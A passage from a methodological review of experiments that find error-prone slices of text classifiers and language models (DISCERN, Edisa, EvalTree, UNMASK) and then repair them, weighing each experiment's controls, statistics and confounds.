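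On the 1,140 test questions, accuracy rose only from 72.1% to 72.45%, which is four more correct answers. Suppose retraining fixed four errors and introduced none. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would still favour the retrained one with a probability of 1 in 16. Retraining usually introduces some errors as well as fixing others, which makes a net gain of four even weaker evidence of improvement.

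The baseline also comes from a public leaderboard, so the two models may differ in other ways. The experiment has no control using a random set of Wikipedia sentences, so it provides almost no evidence about the rules. This obvious control was especially important because RoBERTa's original training data already included Wikipedia.

### Writing new examples from a description

Menon and Srivastava used DISCERN's descriptions of error-prone clusters to produce training data. They first trained DistilBERT on 1,500 to 4,000 texts per task, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 1,000 more from the descriptions. As a control, they also had it write 1,000 texts from examples in the clusters, without the descriptions. The table shows average accuracy over five runs.

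| New training texts | Question types (TREC) | News topics (AG News) | Sentiment of Covid tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Written from examples | 78.0% | 80.7% | 48.1% |
| Written from descriptions | 79.2% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

On TREC, the control adds 19.6 points without the descriptions, so they account for little of the more than 20 points gained with them. The difference between the last two rows was significant on AG News.

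Both methods use the same clusters, so the control tests only whether the descriptions help. Testing whether the clusters are worth repairing would require a comparison with texts based on randomly chosen clusters. Menon and Srivastava also measured accuracy on the validation set in which they had found the clusters. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the control texts by imitating validation examples, and some may have been close to copies. This is a serious concern because the error rate in the median error-prone cluster on TREC fell so far, from 100% to 3% with the control texts and to zero with the descriptions.

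### Choosing examples by slice or by confidence

Random data is a weak control. A developer can also select the texts on which the classifier is least confident, without finding any slices.

Menon and Srivastava compared three ways of choosing real texts from a large pool to add to the training data. Texts that fitted DISCERN's descriptions helped more than random ones, especially on TREC and the Covid tweets. Texts on which the classifier was least confident mostly helped even more, particularly when only a few were added, though the gap narrowed with more texts. A developer who only wants higher accuracy would usually have done better to choose texts by the classifier's confidence than by the descriptions.

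Hua and colleagues got a better result for slices with Edisa. They trained BERT to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, starting with 1% of the training data. In each round, Edisa searched a labelled validation set for error slices and selected new training examples that fell into them. With 3,000 to 10,000 training examples, BERT was significantly more accurate than when examples were selected at random, by confidence or with Domino. By 16,000 examples, selection by confidence worked as well as Edisa.

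The comparison covers ten runs of each method, but only one dataset and one classifier. Edisa also uses the classifier's confidence to form its slices, so some of its advantage may come from using confidence better. It needs many labels that the comparison doesn't count. Hua and colleagues recommend a validation set at least twice the size of the test set, which would be about 11,000 examples here. Adding those to the training data might have helped more than using them to find slices.

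### Correcting predictions without retraining

Hua and colleagues also used Edisa to change BERT's predictions directly. In a task with two classes, they simply switched the label of every text that fell into an error slice. If a share *p* of *n* switched predictions were wrong, the number of correct predictions changes by

*n* × (2*p* − 1).

In a two-class task, switching 40 predictions of which 24 were wrong corrects 24 and makes 16 wrong, for a net gain of eight correct answers. If fewer than half were wrong, switching does harm. For tasks with more classes, the new label was the most common correct label in the slice, and a prediction was switched only when the classifier's confidence was low.

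The gains varied a lot between datasets. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Datasets | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | +2.80 | +2.92 | −0.21 |
| The six that are not online comments | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.07 |

Most of the improvement came from comments about gender and race, where BERT and RoBERTa were easy to improve because their error rates were 40% to 45% on a two-class task.

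The control switched the least confident predictions instead. For BERT and RoBERTa, Edisa beat it by about three points on average. (The paper gives 4.7 for RoBERTa, but its nine figures average 3.1.) This control is weak because, if a two-class classifier's confidence is accurate, even its least confident predictions are right at least half of the time, so switching them can't be expected to help. Training the classifier further on the validation labels that Edisa used would be a more informative comparison, but the paper doesn't include it.

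In another test, the classifier gave no prediction for texts that fell into one of Edisa's error slices. Accuracy on the remaining texts rose by 4.0 points for BERT, 4.2 for RoBERTa and 1.2 for ELECTRA. A fair control is to leave out the least confident predictions instead. Edisa beat this control by about two points for BERT and RoBERTa, but by only 0.05 points for ELECTRA.

### Newer experiments

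In 2025, Zeng and colleagues tested repair on language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. A model wrote new training problems about the weak skills that EvalTree had found, and for the control it wrote the same number from a general description of the benchmark. Over five runs, training on the weak-skill problems gave significantly higher accuracy on a separate test set than training on the control problems. It also gave slightly higher accuracy than training on problems taken directly from the benchmark.

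This design avoids finding and scoring weaknesses on the same data, and the control accounts for the domain and the amount of data. But a list of specific skills may also produce more varied problems than one general description, which could explain some of the gain. Variety is probably not the whole explanation, because two other methods of finding weaknesses also gave specific descriptions but led to smaller gains. A comparison with problems about randomly chosen skills from EvalTree's tree would show whether targeting weaknesses helps beyond adding variety.

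*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) repairs text classifiers using conditions written as short pieces of Python code. It looks for shortcuts, features that a classifier wrongly treats as signs of a label. For example, a toxicity classifier may treat any mention of a religion as a sign of toxicity and so misclassify harmless comments that mention one. A language model proposes the conditions. The program keeps those associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then edits texts to remove each feature and checks whether the prediction changes.

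For the repair, they built a training set in which each feature was equally common in toxic and harmless comments, and retrained only BERT's last layer on it. They then measured accuracy on 16 groups of test comments, the toxic and the harmless ones that mention each of eight identities. To test the search itself, they kept the repair the same and changed only where the conditions came from:

| Source of the conditions | Accuracy on the worst group | Accuracy on all comments |
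|---|---|---|
| No repair | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Single words most associated with a label | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| Single words that also passed UNMASK's statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| A language model's proposals, untested | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

This comparison tests the search better than a comparison with no repair, and it uses a separate test set. It also shows that UNMASK's repair improved the worst group by almost 13 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1.6 points, which is 160 more errors per 10,000 comments.

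The table has no row for random conditions. Toxic comments are a small minority in the original data, but any condition would have produced a training set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. That balance alone could make BERT better at recognising toxic comments, so some of the gain over no repair may not come from the conditions. The balance can't explain the differences between the four repairs, because it is the same in all of them.

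Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a repair that they expected to fail. On film reviews, they found conditions, such as words of praise, that were strongly associated with the label, but removing the words hardly changed BERT's predictions. Repairing BERT on eight of these conditions lowered its accuracy from 92.1% to 91.9% on film reviews and from 79.0% to 75.3% on tweets. This result, from a single run, fits the idea that a repair helps only if the classifier relies on the feature.

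The repair also depends on how the conditions are used. With another repair method, which trains the classifier alongside a small model that sees only the conditions, the classifier reached 66.0% on the worst group using UNMASK's conditions and 69.3% using single words. For each of the eight identities, UNMASK's version did better on harmless comments but worse on toxic ones. A disappointing repair may therefore be due to the repair method, even when the conditions describe a real weakness.
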